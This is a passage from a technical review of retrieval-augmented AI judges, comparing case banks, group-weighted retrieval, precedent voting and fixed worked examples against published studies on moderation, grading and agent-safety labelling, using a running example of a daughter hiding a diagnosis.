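Two cases can share a verdict without being similar. The surprise party and the patient who did not want to know are both labeled "acceptable", but for unrelated reasons. A retriever that learned to group them would be a rough classifier of right and wrong. It would retrieve cases labeled acceptable for requests it had already classified as acceptable, and their verdicts would then seem to confirm that classification.

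There is some evidence that training an embedding model on the right subject doesn't guarantee better results. Chen and colleagues tested their content filter with two embedding models. DRAGON RoBERTa is a general retriever, trained to match queries with documents. WPIE is a small model that Meta trained on content moderation data, and it also directly estimates whether a text is unsafe. The researchers tested the filter on clean prompts and on eight altered versions, with changes such as typos and split words. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when the filter ranks every unsafe prompt above every safe one.

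| Test prompts | General retriever | Trained on moderation data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Typos | 0.877 | 0.789 |
| Similar-looking characters | 0.805 | 0.746 |
| Split words | 0.910 | 0.850 |
| Average of all nine versions | 0.938 | 0.912 |

The same language model without retrieval averaged 0.908, so the choice of embedding model accounted for most of the benefit of retrieval on this test. On a second set of prompts, from outside the training distribution, the general retriever again scored higher, 0.920 to 0.901.

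These figures don't show that the general retriever was better at finding morally similar cases. Both retrievers scored perfectly on clean text, so the whole difference comes from altered spelling. The scores also measure the filter's final answers rather than the examples it retrieved. And WPIE had only four layers and had learned to classify texts, not to group cases that share the same reasons. The comparison is a reason not to choose an embedding model because its training data sounds relevant, but it didn't test training on reasons.

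### Weighting by whose verdicts are sought

All these measures rank cases in the same order regardless of whose verdict the judge is trying to predict. In *Spica*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that retrieval should also account for differences between groups' values. Their framework stores scenarios in a bank and uses "group-informed" metrics to choose which ones to show a model as examples. To evaluate it, they collected input from 544 people in four demographic groups. The model used the examples to steer its own responses towards a group's preferences and was not acting as a judge.

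A simple formula shows how group verdicts can change a search. It multiplies each case's similarity s by |2P − 1|, where P is the share of the group that found the conduct acceptable. The second factor is 1 if the group is unanimous and 0 if it is evenly split. For example, 10% of former patients and 70% of carers found it acceptable for the son to hide a diagnosis from his father. Suppose the bank also contains a case in which a nurse puts off telling a patient until his family arrives, and that former patients are evenly split on it while 96% of carers approve.

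| Case | Similarity to the request | Score for former patients | Score for carers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Nurse | 0.90 | 0 | 0.83 |

If the system ranks cases by similarity alone, the nurse's case comes first for every judge. With the group weighting, the son's case comes first for a judge that seeks former patients' verdicts, while the nurse's case still comes first for a judge that seeks carers' verdicts.

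The drawback is that the search now favors cases the group agrees on. If former patients are evenly split on the case most like the daughter's request, the judge should have that information, because the split suggests that her request is contested too. A developer could reserve one place in the window for the closest case, however the group voted.

*ValuesRAG* uses group values differently, drawing on the World Values Survey to give a model cultural and demographic information while it generates text. This information might help a judge when no decided case is similar, but a group's general attitude to family or authority is less specific than its verdict on a daughter who hides a diagnosis.

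### Testing a retriever

A developer can test a retriever before connecting it to a judge. The simplest test removes each case from the bank in turn, retrieves its k nearest neighbours, and counts how many carry the same verdict:

A(k) = (1/N) Σⱼ (1/k) Σᵢ [yᵢ = yⱼ]

N is the number of cases, i runs over the k neighbours of case j, and the bracket is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if not. The result needs a baseline, which is how often two cases drawn at random agree. If 80% of the bank carries the verdict "acceptable", that is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time, so a retriever that scores 70% does little better than chance. Where people were divided, the developer can compare the shares of votes instead of the majority verdicts.

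A retriever that only recognises topics can still score well on this test if, for example, nearly all the stored cases about surprise parties are acceptable and nearly all those about fraud are not. A harder test uses pairs of cases that differ in one fact, like the two requests at the start of this section. People should judge both versions first, since the developer may be wrong about which facts change the verdict. If they give the two versions different verdicts, the developer removes both from the bank and checks whether the neighbours of each one mostly share its verdict.

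A retriever that ignores the decisive fact will return the same neighbours for both versions of a case, so their majority verdict will be right for one version and wrong for the other. If the developer scores each version separately, the retriever gets 50%, which may look like partial success. Scoring by pair is less misleading, because the retriever gets 0% when both versions have to be right.

Some pairs should also differ only in wording or in a fact that doesn't matter, such as the town where the mother lives. Otherwise a retriever that reacts strongly to every change could pass the test.

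| Change to the daughter's request | Expected effect on people's verdict | What the retriever should do |
|---|---|---|
| Mother has asked not to be told | Reverses | Return neighbours with the other verdict |
| Mother lives in a different town | None | Return much the same neighbours |
| Same facts in different words | None | Return much the same neighbours |

If the judge will accept or distinguish the retrieved cases, retrieving the decisive precedent matters more than agreement between verdicts. For a sample of requests, people could read widely in the case bank and mark the cases that ought to govern each one. The developer would then measure how often the search retrieves at least one of the marked cases. A search that returns the doctor's case along with four irrelevant ones does badly on agreement, but it still gives the judge the decisive precedent.

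The pairs also have to cover more than one kind of fact, because a retriever trained on patients who did and did not ask may learn only that distinction. A developer should keep some distinctions out of training, such as whether a promise was made under pressure or whether a borrower could afford to repay, and test the retriever on those. With 100 such test pairs, a success rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so detecting a small difference between two retrievers would take several hundred pairs.

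## Do retrieved precedents make labels match human verdicts more often?

In most published tests, a judge that sees similar past cases agrees with people more often than one that sees only written rules or no guidance, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. These tests cover content moderation, toxicity ratings, the quality and safety of AI systems' work, and a few human rights cases. None of them has the judge decide whether conduct like the daughter's is morally acceptable. They also differ in what counts as a correct answer, which affects how much a gain matters.

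### Precedents against written rules

Chen and Zhang made the most direct comparison by having GPT-4 Turbo decide each case twice, once from a group's written guidelines and once by a binding vote among the precedents it selected from the 15 nearest cases. They also recruited 95 people to follow one procedure or the other. For a Reddit comment, the correct answer was what the moderators had done. For a social media post, it was the group's average toxicity rating, rounded to a whole number from 1 to 5.

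The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each process was with precedents than with written rules.

| Group | Gain for people | Gain for the model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games moderators | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus moderators | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole moderators | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic content but never been its target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
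| Raters who had seen it and been its target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

Users of r/AmItheAsshole describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The task was to predict whether moderators would keep or remove a comment, so it did not test moral judgment of the conflicts themselves. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents helped less on this subreddit because its moderators were lenient even in ambiguous cases, such as stories that looked invented.

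The human results come from very few cases. Each person judged a batch of ten, and the researchers collected judgments on three batches for r/AmItheAsshole, two for r/Games and only one for r/Coronavirus, so the 23.3-point gain there comes from ten comments. The evidence for the model's gains is stronger. Three of the four significant gains would remain significant after a standard correction for testing five groups (a threshold of p = 0.01), and the fourth narrowly misses it at p = 0.011.

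Some of the improvement may come from the judge learning how strict the moderators are, rather than from comparing similar cases. Written rules don't show how strictly moderators apply them. If moderators remove 50 of 100 comments and a judge working from the rules alone removes 80, the two must disagree on at least 30. Fifteen past decisions give the judge some idea of the moderators' strictness, even if none of the old comments resembles the new one.

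*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a newer system that also uses votes. It extracts structured facts from a comment, retrieves precedents, and decides by whether enough of them agree. The researchers tested it on three subreddits, taking a dataset's existing labels as correct. Between 87% and 90% of the comments it flagged were violations according to those labels, and it caught between 90% and 92% of all violations. It did better on both measures than Class-RAG, the safety classifier Llama Guard, and a prompt with a few worked examples.

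### What selecting the precedents adds

A judge could skip the selection step and take the most common verdict among all the retrieved cases. Chen and Zhang plotted the accuracy of this plain nearest-neighbour vote as a reference line, but they did not report a test of whether selecting precedents improved on it. A plain vote can be quite accurate, so beating written rules doesn't prove that the model was good at identifying irrelevant cases. If each retrieved verdict had a 60% chance of being right for the new case, independently of the others, the majority of 15 would be right 79% of the time. Neighbouring cases are rarely independent, so the real benefit of voting would be smaller.

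A second reference line, the oracle, shows the best accuracy that selecting from the retrieved cases could achieve. It counts a decision as correct if at least one retrieved case has the correct verdict. With small windows, the retrieved cases sometimes all had the wrong verdict, so the oracle fell below 100%. It reached 100% more consistently with larger windows.

When there are only two possible verdicts, a large set of retrieved comments will almost always include at least one whose verdict matches the human one. If moderators had kept 70% of the stored comments, 15 comments drawn at random would include at least one removal 99.5% of the time. A high oracle score is therefore weak evidence that the search found relevant cases.

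Chen and Zhang tested how many cases a judge needs by simulating windows of 1, 3, 5 and 10, discarding any selected precedent that ranked below the cutoff. Accuracy levelled off at about three cases for the toxicity raters who had never been targets and at about five for r/Coronavirus, but it was still rising at ten for r/Games. Windows of one or three gave erratic results. The paper's abstract calls larger windows beneficial, but the researchers found no consistent relationship between window size and accuracy and no significant difference between neighbouring sizes. They advise choosing a window large enough to reach the plateau, which a developer can find only by testing on cases with known verdicts.

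The study also tested whether precedents need to be binding, but only with people, because the full set of cases would not fit in the model's prompt. After choosing precedents, each participant gave a final decision that could depart from them. These free decisions did not significantly beat written rules in the four groups where binding votes had. On r/AmItheAsshole, binding votes had not significantly beaten the rules, but free decisions beat the rules by 20 points.

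Since the same people had read the same cases, the gain in those four groups seems to have come from counting the verdicts rather than from reading the cases. But a real improvement could easily go undetected in batches of ten or twenty comments, and the researchers report no direct test of free decisions against binding ones. The result also may not apply to language models. Several later systems show a model all the retrieved cases at once and let it decide, and some improve a great deal.

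### Which cases the bank needs

Chen and colleagues at Meta showed in 2024 that results depend heavily on what the bank contains. Their content filter, Class-RAG, consists of an embedding model, a bank of labelled prompts, a search module, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned to classify a prompt using the retrieved examples. To build the bank, they sorted the training prompts for each concept into seven clusters of safe prompts and seven of unsafe ones, then kept the most central prompt from each cluster, which gave them 7,050 cases.

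They then tried the filter on I2P++, a dataset unlike the one they had trained it on. With the original library, its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.229 out of 1, compared with 0.361 for a small moderation classifier that didn't use retrieval. After they added 1,691 cases to the library from the validation portions of I2P++ and a second outside dataset, the filter's score rose to 0.791 without further training.

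The improvement shows that a judge can adapt to unfamiliar material through its case bank alone, but the test was easy. The unsafe prompts in I2P++ come from an earlier collection of unsafe prompts, while the safe ones are photo captions that the researchers assumed were safe rather than having people judge them. The filter may also have learned from the new cases that anything worded like a caption is safe. A moral case bank would have the same weakness if its acceptable cases all came from a medical ethics textbook and its unacceptable ones from an online forum.

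The researchers also averaged the score over the clean prompts and eight versions with altered text. The table in their paper gives this average as 0.912 for the enlarged library, which must be an error, because the highest of the nine scores in that column is 0.843. The nine scores average about 0.68, close to the 0.677 in the paper's text.

They used the same average to measure the effect of library size:

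| Outside cases added to the original 7,050 | Average score on I2P++ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 |
| 212 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 |

The first 212 cases account for 60% of the total gain. The researchers chose them by clustering, so even this small set covered the outside datasets broadly. For the daughter's request, a developer would probably gain more from 200 varied cases about families and illness than from several thousand more about other subjects. On the second outside dataset, which resembled the training data, the average was already 0.914 and rose only to 0.974.

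Showing the filter more examples at a time also helped. With the enlarged library, the average on I2P++ was 0.632 with two examples, 0.677 with four, 0.715 with six and 0.721 with eight, so examples beyond the sixth added little. The average was 0.303 with no examples, higher than with four examples from the unsuitable original library.

### Combining cases with principles or reasons

Class-RAG's model had to work from labelled cases and short explanations. Databricks' MemAlign judge also gets general guidelines drawn from experts' comments.

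In its own tests, the company drew both guidelines and retrieved cases from up to 50 examples per dataset, and tested the judge on the rest. The datasets covered factual correctness, faithfulness to a source, safety, preferences between two responses, and detailed quality criteria such as the use of humour. A judgment counted as correct if it matched the dataset's label. For safety, medical experts had produced the labels by assessing answers from the health company Flo Health on 12 criteria.

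For categories, Databricks counted exact matches. For numerical scores it used the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average scores from the experts and the judge, s_x² and s_y² are the variances of those scores, and s_xy is their covariance. The coefficient is 1 only if the two sets of scores are identical. Suppose experts score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the CCC is only 0.71. The CCC is a suitable measure for training labels because a judge that scores every answer too high gives the wrong scores even if it ranks the answers correctly.

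Databricks compared MemAlign with three prompt optimisers, which are programs that rewrite a judge's instructions and keep the versions that score best on labelled examples. On new examples, MemAlign judged factual correctness better than the optimisers and did about as well on everything else. It was also much cheaper and faster, at about $0.03 and 40 seconds per judge, against $1 to $5 and 9 to 85 minutes. On examples it had learned from, MemAlign often scored above 90%, while the optimisers scored in the 70s and 80s. Those scores are weak evidence of how it would do on new cases, because the judge can retrieve the same example it is judging, along with the expert's verdict.

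These results can't show how much of the benefit came from retrieval. On one dataset, about interpreting technical terms, Databricks removed the principles and the examples in turn, and the judge did worse each time. *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, by a second team at the company (Nosov, Martinović and colleagues), reports a more detailed test on 50 data-analysis notebooks written by an AI system. Experts scored each notebook from 1 to 3 on up to nine aspects, and the researchers measured the average gap between the judge's scores and the experts'. They tested the judge only on notebooks it had not learned from.

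Three of the nine aspects improved significantly:

| Aspect of the notebook | Error before | Principles and retrieved examples | Principles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 0.680 | 0.180 | 0.260 |
| Using the trained model | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.268 |
| Handling missing data | 0.474 | 0.053 | No improvement |

Nosov and colleagues found that their judge graded almost every aspect of notebooks less accurately without retrieved examples. They had expected the examples to confuse it, because they had so few notebooks to retrieve from that the nearest might not be similar. With principles alone, the judge's error in grading how notebooks recorded their experiments rose from 0.062 to 0.396, so the examples seem to have kept it from applying the principles too broadly. A moral judge given a principle against deception might likewise condemn surprise parties unless it also saw cases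 that people had approved.

The exception was data exploration, the aspect on which the human graders disagreed most. MemAlign increased the judge's error there by 0.13, though this could be chance, and removing the examples may have helped. Precedents with single verdicts may therefore help least with the moral questions that divide people most.

In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, an independent team (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of storing an explanation with each case. They tested six language models on seven tasks, none of which involved moral judgment. Three tasks had factual or logical answers, and in the other four the model had to pick which of two games, books, films or anime titles was in a particular person's history. After answering each training question, the model saw the correct answer and wrote a critique that restated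 it, explained why it was right, and drew a more general lesson.

Five similar examples with only their answers raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points over no examples. Including the critiques raised the gain to 7.6 points, and a summary of all the critiques brought it to 8.1. These results somewhat support storing reasons as well as verdicts, although the models wrote the critiques themselves.

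The effect of examples varied widely between models. Across the seven tasks, examples with only their answers raised GPT-5's accuracy by about 13 points on average but lowered GPT-4o mini's by about one. The benefit was greatest on tasks whose answers a model could not have learned beforehand. On the four preference tasks, GPT-5 averaged 52% without examples, close to guessing, and 69% with them. On a set of medical claims, where one fact seldom helps with another, its accuracy rose only from 70.0% to 71.2%. Examples would probably help a model predict a group's view of the daughter's message more than they helped with the medical claims but less than with the preference tasks, because a model has learned a lot about common moral opinion but much less about what former patients in particular would accept.

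### Judging whether an AI agent acted safely

Of these tests, the one in *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is closest to judging conduct. The judge reads a record of actions taken by an AI agent (a model that can, for example, send emails or run code) and decides whether the agent behaved safely. A decision counted as correct if it matched the label of safe or unsafe that human annotators gave.

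The judge notes the setting of each record, the type of risk, and how the agent behaved. A clustering program then picks about a tenth of the records as stored cases. The judge receives the correct label for each stored case and writes out reasoning that leads to it. For a new record, the system finds the eight stored cases with the most similar content. It keeps the three closest to the new record in setting, risk and behaviour, and gives them to the judge as examples with their reasoning.

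Luo and colleagues tested ten models on the existing R-Judge benchmark and a new one they built, and report that all ten improved on every dataset. On the main safety portion of the new benchmark, accuracy rose from 68% to 91% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, from 82% to 87% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 54% to 76% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers excluded the stored cases from the test, but those cases came from the same dataset as the test records and had labels from the same source. Gains would probably be smaller for a developer whose stored cases matched new requests less closely.

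They also varied what the Gemini judge saw on R-Judge:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No past cases | 81.2% |
| Every stored case, with reasoning | 72.0% |
| Three random cases, with reasoning | 82.8% |
| Three similar cases, without reasoning | 83.3% |
| Three cases with similar content, with reasoning | 94.1% |
| The full system | 96.1% |

Neither similarity nor reasoning raised accuracy much alone, but together they raised it by about 15 points. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that retrieving *similar* cases matters, because the judge with random cases had the same number of examples and the same kind of reasoning. Comparing setting, risk and behaviour improved accuracy by only two points over ordinary similarity of content. The system was also fragile. Without the clustering step, accuracy fell to 73.6%, below that of the judge with no cases.

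Luo and colleagues base their claim of human-level accuracy on a comparison between the Gemini judge and the average individual annotator. On three of the six datasets they compared, the judge scored 96.1% against the annotator average of 95.7% (R-Judge), 99.4% against 99.3% (a benchmark of harmful tasks), and 93.2% against 94.3% (the security portion of their own benchmark).

Human agreement on moral questions can be far lower. In the example of the son who hid his father's diagnosis, 60 of 100 people condemned him and 40 did not. Two people picked at random from a population split this way would agree only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. Even a judge that always gave the majority verdict would match a random person only 60% of the time. An accuracy of 96% on such cases would be a sign that the test was flawed.

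The researchers labelled the ambiguous records twice, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one. Without past cases, Gemini matched the lenient labels better (83%, versus 68% for the strict ones), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the strict labels better (83%, versus 74% for the lenient ones). With past cases labelled by the relevant standard, Gemini reached 91% on both versions, while Claude reached 92% on the strict labels and 86% on the lenient ones. So past cases can show a judge which standard to apply, even when the records are the same. A judge might label the daughter's request differently depending on whether the past verdicts came from former patients or carers.

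### Where retrieval helped little or lowered accuracy

Some models make poor use of precedents. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports a test in which models were given the five most similar comments from the same subreddit and had to identify violations and the rule each one broke. With precedents alone, Jev-compact scored 58.3 out of 100 and Laya scored 47.3. Laya gained much less from precedents than Jev-compact did, and it often behaved like a general detector of bad comments instead of identifying the rule that applied.

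Retrieval can even make more capable models less accurate. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, asked models to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in 13 cases on freedom of assembly. Their system retrieved passages from the Court's guide to its case law rather than individual precedents, so this tests a case bank only indirectly. But the questions, such as whether a restriction was necessary in a democratic society, are closer to moral judgment than those in comment moderation.

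Across all the models, accuracy was 73% without retrieval and 7 percentage points higher with passages chosen by similarity. GPT-4o went from 10 correct predictions out of 13 to all 13, but GPT-5 fell from 11 to 7 at its high reasoning setting and from 10 to 8 at its low setting. Engel and colleagues got better results from a map of the Court's legal tests, with the relevant precedents attached to each test. Retrieving from this map raised accuracy by 14 points. When the map and the similar passages were first combined into an outline of the questions to answer, the gain was 23 points, and GPT-5 got all 13 cases right at both settings. With only 13 cases, each one changes a model's accuracy by almost 8 points, and most of the newer models may have seen the decisions in training. Still, the results suggest that a judge can benefit from knowing which question a precedent answers. TRUTH-TELLER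 and the factor-based systems were built on a similar assumption.

Higher agreement doesn't always mean better judgment, because a model can copy the verdicts it is shown. Recorded verdicts can sway other models besides DeepSeek. In an experiment with invented company policies, Yao and colleagues found that switching the recorded verdicts moved the approval rates of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 by about 31 points each. Copying raises agreement with people when a new case deserves the same verdict as its neighbours and lowers it otherwise. Most of these tests draw the stored cases and the test cases from the same source, which favours a judge that copies.

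A developer can check whether a judge is just copying the majority verdict among the retrieved cases by scoring it separately on test cases where that majority is right and where it is wrong. Suppose the majority is right for 80 cases out of 100. A judge that always copies it gets those 80 right and the other 20 wrong. A second judge gets 72 of the 80 right and 12 of the 20, for a total of 84. The totals are close, but only the second judge might label the daughter's request correctly when the search returns two approved concealments and one condemned one.

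## When are retrieved cases better than a fixed set of worked examples?

A fixed set of examples avoids errors from a bad search, but it may not include a case like the one being judged. Retrieval should therefore be most useful for unusual requests, and fixed examples for common requests that all have to meet the same standard. Few researchers have compared the two directly. Those who did used tasks such as spotting careless peer reviews and moderating posts, rather than judging conduct, and most of the differences they found were small.

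### What each does to a label

Suppose a developer puts the same five examples about honesty before every request. In one, people accept a surprise party, and in another they condemn a doctor for lying to a patient who asked for the results. The other three concern a job reference, a used car and a compliment on a bad haircut. The doctor example applies to the daughter's request. But when a couple wants help hiding from their son that he was adopted, none of the five is close and the judge has to work from the principle, whereas a case bank might contain several verdicts on adoption. The five examples also can't be binding, because a vote among them would give every response the same label.

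Developers can add a new verdict to a case bank without affecting how the judge treats unrelated requests. In *Case as Judge*, developers change a moderation policy by editing the labels of precedents, without changing the models. A fixed example is just as quick to edit, but the edit affects every label, and adding an example lengthens every prompt unless it replaces an old one.

Fixed examples make it easier to treat similar requests alike. If two daughters word the same request differently, a search may return different cases for each, and the choice of cases can affect the label. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026), which uses language models to judge whether documents answer a search query, reports that results for individual queries varied substantially with the examples chosen. Fixed examples can also distort labels, as Yao and colleagues' results on refund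 decisions suggest, but the developer can measure that distortion once, before training starts.

The developer can also read all five examples in a fixed set and test the exact prompt on a few hundred cases with known verdicts. A bank of 2,000 cases contains about 265 trillion sets of five. A search would return only a tiny fraction of them, but the developer can't know which until the policy has written its responses.

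### Coverage and prompt cost

If one request in 500 is about hiding an adoption, and the developer draws cases at random from past requests, the chance that n cases include at least one such request is 1 − (499/500)ⁿ. That is 1% for five cases, 10% for 50 and 98% for 2,000. Missing one rare kind of request would hardly matter, but 200 kinds this rare would make up 40% of all requests.

Fixed examples are cheaper because model providers can store, or cache, their processing of the start of a prompt and charge less when a later prompt starts the same way. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $0.26 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) for the model DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, assuming that 70% of the tokens come from the cache. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, cached tokens cost about $0.07 per million and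 new ones about $0.70.

The table assumes 500 tokens of instructions, 200 for each example, and 500 for the new request and response. Instructions and fixed examples come from the cache, while retrieved examples are new every time.

| Examples in the prompt | Chance that an adoption case is available | Input cost of 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 fixed | 1% | $45.50 |
| 50 fixed | 10% | $108.50 |
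| 5 retrieved from 2,000 | 98% | $108.50 |

The 98% is the chance that the bank contains such a case. If the search retrieves it 80% of the time when it is there, the judge's prompt will include one 79% of the time. The costs exclude the search and the judge's output. Reasoning of 300 tokens per label would add $54 to every row at Ke and colleagues' price of $1.80 per million output tokens.

On these assumptions, five retrieved examples cost as much as 50 fixed ones. A developer who can afford retrieval should therefore consider a much longer fixed prompt too, which can work very well. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models*, Itoku, Theil and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one concept was essential to another, such as verbal communication to mentoring. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the essential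 concepts with few false alarms. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, rose from 0.33 to 0.83 as the number of randomly chosen examples increased from three to 300. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 0.97 with 200 examples when it reasoned before answering.

Itoku and colleagues suggest that choosing similar examples might reduce the number needed from hundreds to dozens, but they did not test this. Their experts had also agreed on one strict standard, under which a concept was essential only if it was *always* necessary. Moral cases may not share a standard that a model could learn from 200 examples. Longer prompts can also lower accuracy. In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, where each example included a full document, adding examples did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

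### What direct comparisons found

Choosing examples by similarity predates AI judges that look up precedents. Ke and colleagues credit the method to a 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues. Parry, Ganguly and Chandra (2024) treated the choice of examples as a search problem, in which a system could also vary the number of examples, rank them by usefulness and avoid near-duplicates.

In *LAZYREVIEW*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) compared fixed examples with examples chosen for each item. They asked seven small open models whether passages from peer reviews of scientific papers showed "lazy thinking", where a reviewer dismisses a paper for a superficial reason, such as unsurprising results. In a harder task, the models had to identify the kind of lazy thinking. The researchers gave the models one, two or three examples, using either the same randomly chosen examples throughout or examples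 selected for each passage by shared words, embedding similarity, or a method that avoids reusing examples.

The paper's main text reports that fixed examples did best, especially for the models Mistral and Qwen, but its appendix reports that neither the selection method nor the number of examples made a difference. Purkayastha and colleagues cite an earlier finding that random examples beat similar ones, and suggest that models learn the format of a task from examples rather than how to do it. If so, a similar example would teach a model no more than any other.

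This is weak evidence against retrieval. The test had only 50 passages, so each changed accuracy by two percentage points, and a score near 50% had a margin of error of about 14 points. The examples came from earlier rounds of labelling that covered just 50 other passages, so the closest match to a test passage may not have been very similar to it. The embeddings came from GPT2-XL, a model built to generate text rather than to measure similarity.

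The evidence that having an example helped is clearer. A single fixed example raised accuracy on the simpler task by 2 to 21 points, depending on the model. Examples may also have helped people. New annotators working from written guidelines alone had a Cohen's kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With examples added, kappa was 0.48, though on different passages.

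Ke and colleagues' comparison is larger but has no fixed set. Their system combines several models to label text and images, and each prompt contains retrieved examples and decision rules it drew from its earlier mistakes. Five people labelled every item, and an answer counted as correct if at least two of them had given it. On four text datasets with 1,000 test items each, average accuracy was 69.5% without retrieved examples, 70.8% with random ones and 71.8% with the researchers' retrieval method. Another strategy, apparently similarity alone, scored 71.5%. More than half of the gain therefore came from having any examples. Of the 4,000 items, the researchers' method labelled 38 more correctly than random selection did.

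That method multiplies each example's similarity by a weight based on its record. After each use, the weight rises by α(1 − ρ) if the system answered correctly and falls by αρ if it didn't, where ρ is the system's overall accuracy and α sets the step size. With ρ = 0.7 and α = 0.1, a correct answer adds 0.03 and a wrong one subtracts 0.07, so an example keeps its weight on average if the system is right 70% of the time when using it. In a moral case bank, this could penalise cases just because they resemble difficult questions. The doctor's case, for example, has a sound verdict but might lose weight because requests like the daughter's are hard to label.

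Retrieved examples did worse than fixed ones in part of *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). The researchers used models that read text and images to moderate posts from the social network Bluesky, giving them ten examples of each type of violation and ten safe posts. They chose the violation examples at random, by closeness to the average embedding for their type, or by similarity to the post under review. The examples closest to the average, which are the same for every post, worked best on randomly sampled posts.

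One possible reason is that the search looked for similar violations but not for similar safe posts. An innocent post would then appear beside the violations it most resembled and ten safe posts that might not resemble it. A moral judge could have the same problem if it compared a surprise party with the most similar deceptions people had condemned, but not with similar ones they had accepted.

Similar cases beat random ones by about 11 points in Luo and colleagues' tests of whether AI agents had acted safely. Other results are closer to even. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reports that similar examples beat random ones on four of six exam questions, which would happen at least 34% of the time if the methods were equally good. Its examples were questions and answers about grading rather than graded work.

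*FEWMMBENCH* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 small models on questions about images and found that they performed almost equally well with similar and random examples. But the models trained to follow instructions gained little from examples of any kind, so the choice of examples could make little difference to them.

Choosing similar examples may help more when the standard changes from case to case. *LLMs as Assessors* (McKechnie et al., 2026) compares seven ways of choosing examples for judging whether documents are relevant to a search query. It recommends using many examples from the same query, though it tested only one model. Each query has its own standard of relevance, and examples from other queries don't show it. By contrast, the categories of lazy thinking are the same for every peer review. Moral cases probably fall in between. A principle against deception applies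 to cases about both adoption and terminal illness, but what excuses a deception may differ between them.

### Why many comparisons mislead

Some studies compare a complete retrieval system with a simple prompt containing a few fixed examples. *Case as Judge* does this, so its advantage over the prompt could come from retrieval, from extracting facts or from taking a vote. Comparing ten retrieved cases with three fixed ones has a similar problem, because the number of examples might explain the result.

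For a fair comparison, the retrieved and fixed examples also need to come from the same pool. If the retrieved cases include moderators' real decisions but a researcher made up the fixed ones, retrieval may do better because its cases show how strict the moderators are.

Fine-tuning can favour retrieval too. The content filter from Chen and colleagues at Meta might do badly with fixed examples only because they trained it to use retrieved ones. A fair comparison would need a judge without such training, or a separate judge trained for each method.

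Near-copies of test cases in the case bank are probably the easiest problem to miss. Suppose 20% of the test cases have a near-copy in the bank. A judge that retrieves cases gets 98% of these right by copying, and 75% of the rest. Its total is 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 75, or 79.6%. A judge with fixed examples that gets 75% right on both groups looks 4.6 points worse, even though retrieval added nothing on new cases. The method Feng and colleagues proposed for building a case bank makes near-copies likely, because it creates many versions of each case. A developer should keep all the versions of a case together, either in the bank or in the test.

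### A fair test

A fair test would give one judge the same principles and the same new cases under four conditions: no examples, a fixed set, a random set for each case, and the most similar past cases. *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025) compares no examples, random examples and similar examples for grading student work. *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (2026) also includes fixed sets, and every method uses the same language model and draws its examples from the same pool. For moral labels, the developer should also keep the number of examples, the mix of verdicts and the recorded reasons the same across the conditions that use examples.

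| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Fixed set against no examples | Whether these examples help |
| Random set for each case against fixed set | Whether the fixed set was better or worse than average |
| Nearest cases against random set for each case | Whether similarity helps |
| Nearest cases against fixed set | Which method to use |

Without random sets, a lucky choice of fixed examples can look like an advantage of fixed examples in general. Let p(i, S) be the chance that the judge labels case i correctly after seeing the set of examples S. For N test cases,

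average over S of [(1/N) Σᵢ p(i, S)] = (1/N) Σᵢ [average over S of p(i, S)]

A fixed set of examples drawn at random has the same expected accuracy as drawing a new random set for every case. If the developer draws one fixed set at random, it can therefore be more accurate than new random sets only by luck.

A developer wouldn't normally pick fixed examples at random, though, so the test should include a well-chosen set. *SteLLA* (2025) describes a grading system that groups students' answers into clusters and uses the answer nearest the centre of each one as an example. The developer could also try many sets on separate cases and keep the best. Fifty fixed examples may cost no more than five retrieved ones, so repeating the test at equal cost would be useful.

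The judge with no examples should be given good principles. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) reports that a written policy expanded through web research beat human-written examples in all five categories of harmful content, with both models tested. Across Ke and colleagues' seven datasets, a single model averaged 69.8% with automatically improved instructions and 67.6% with similar examples. But when the model sorted social texts, where people often disagreed, it scored 63.3% with similar examples and 58.3% with the improved instructions.

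The test should also include very simple predictions. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a judge that sees up to eight of a person's past judgments and predicts their next one. The judge beat chance but was not significantly better than always predicting the person's most common answer.

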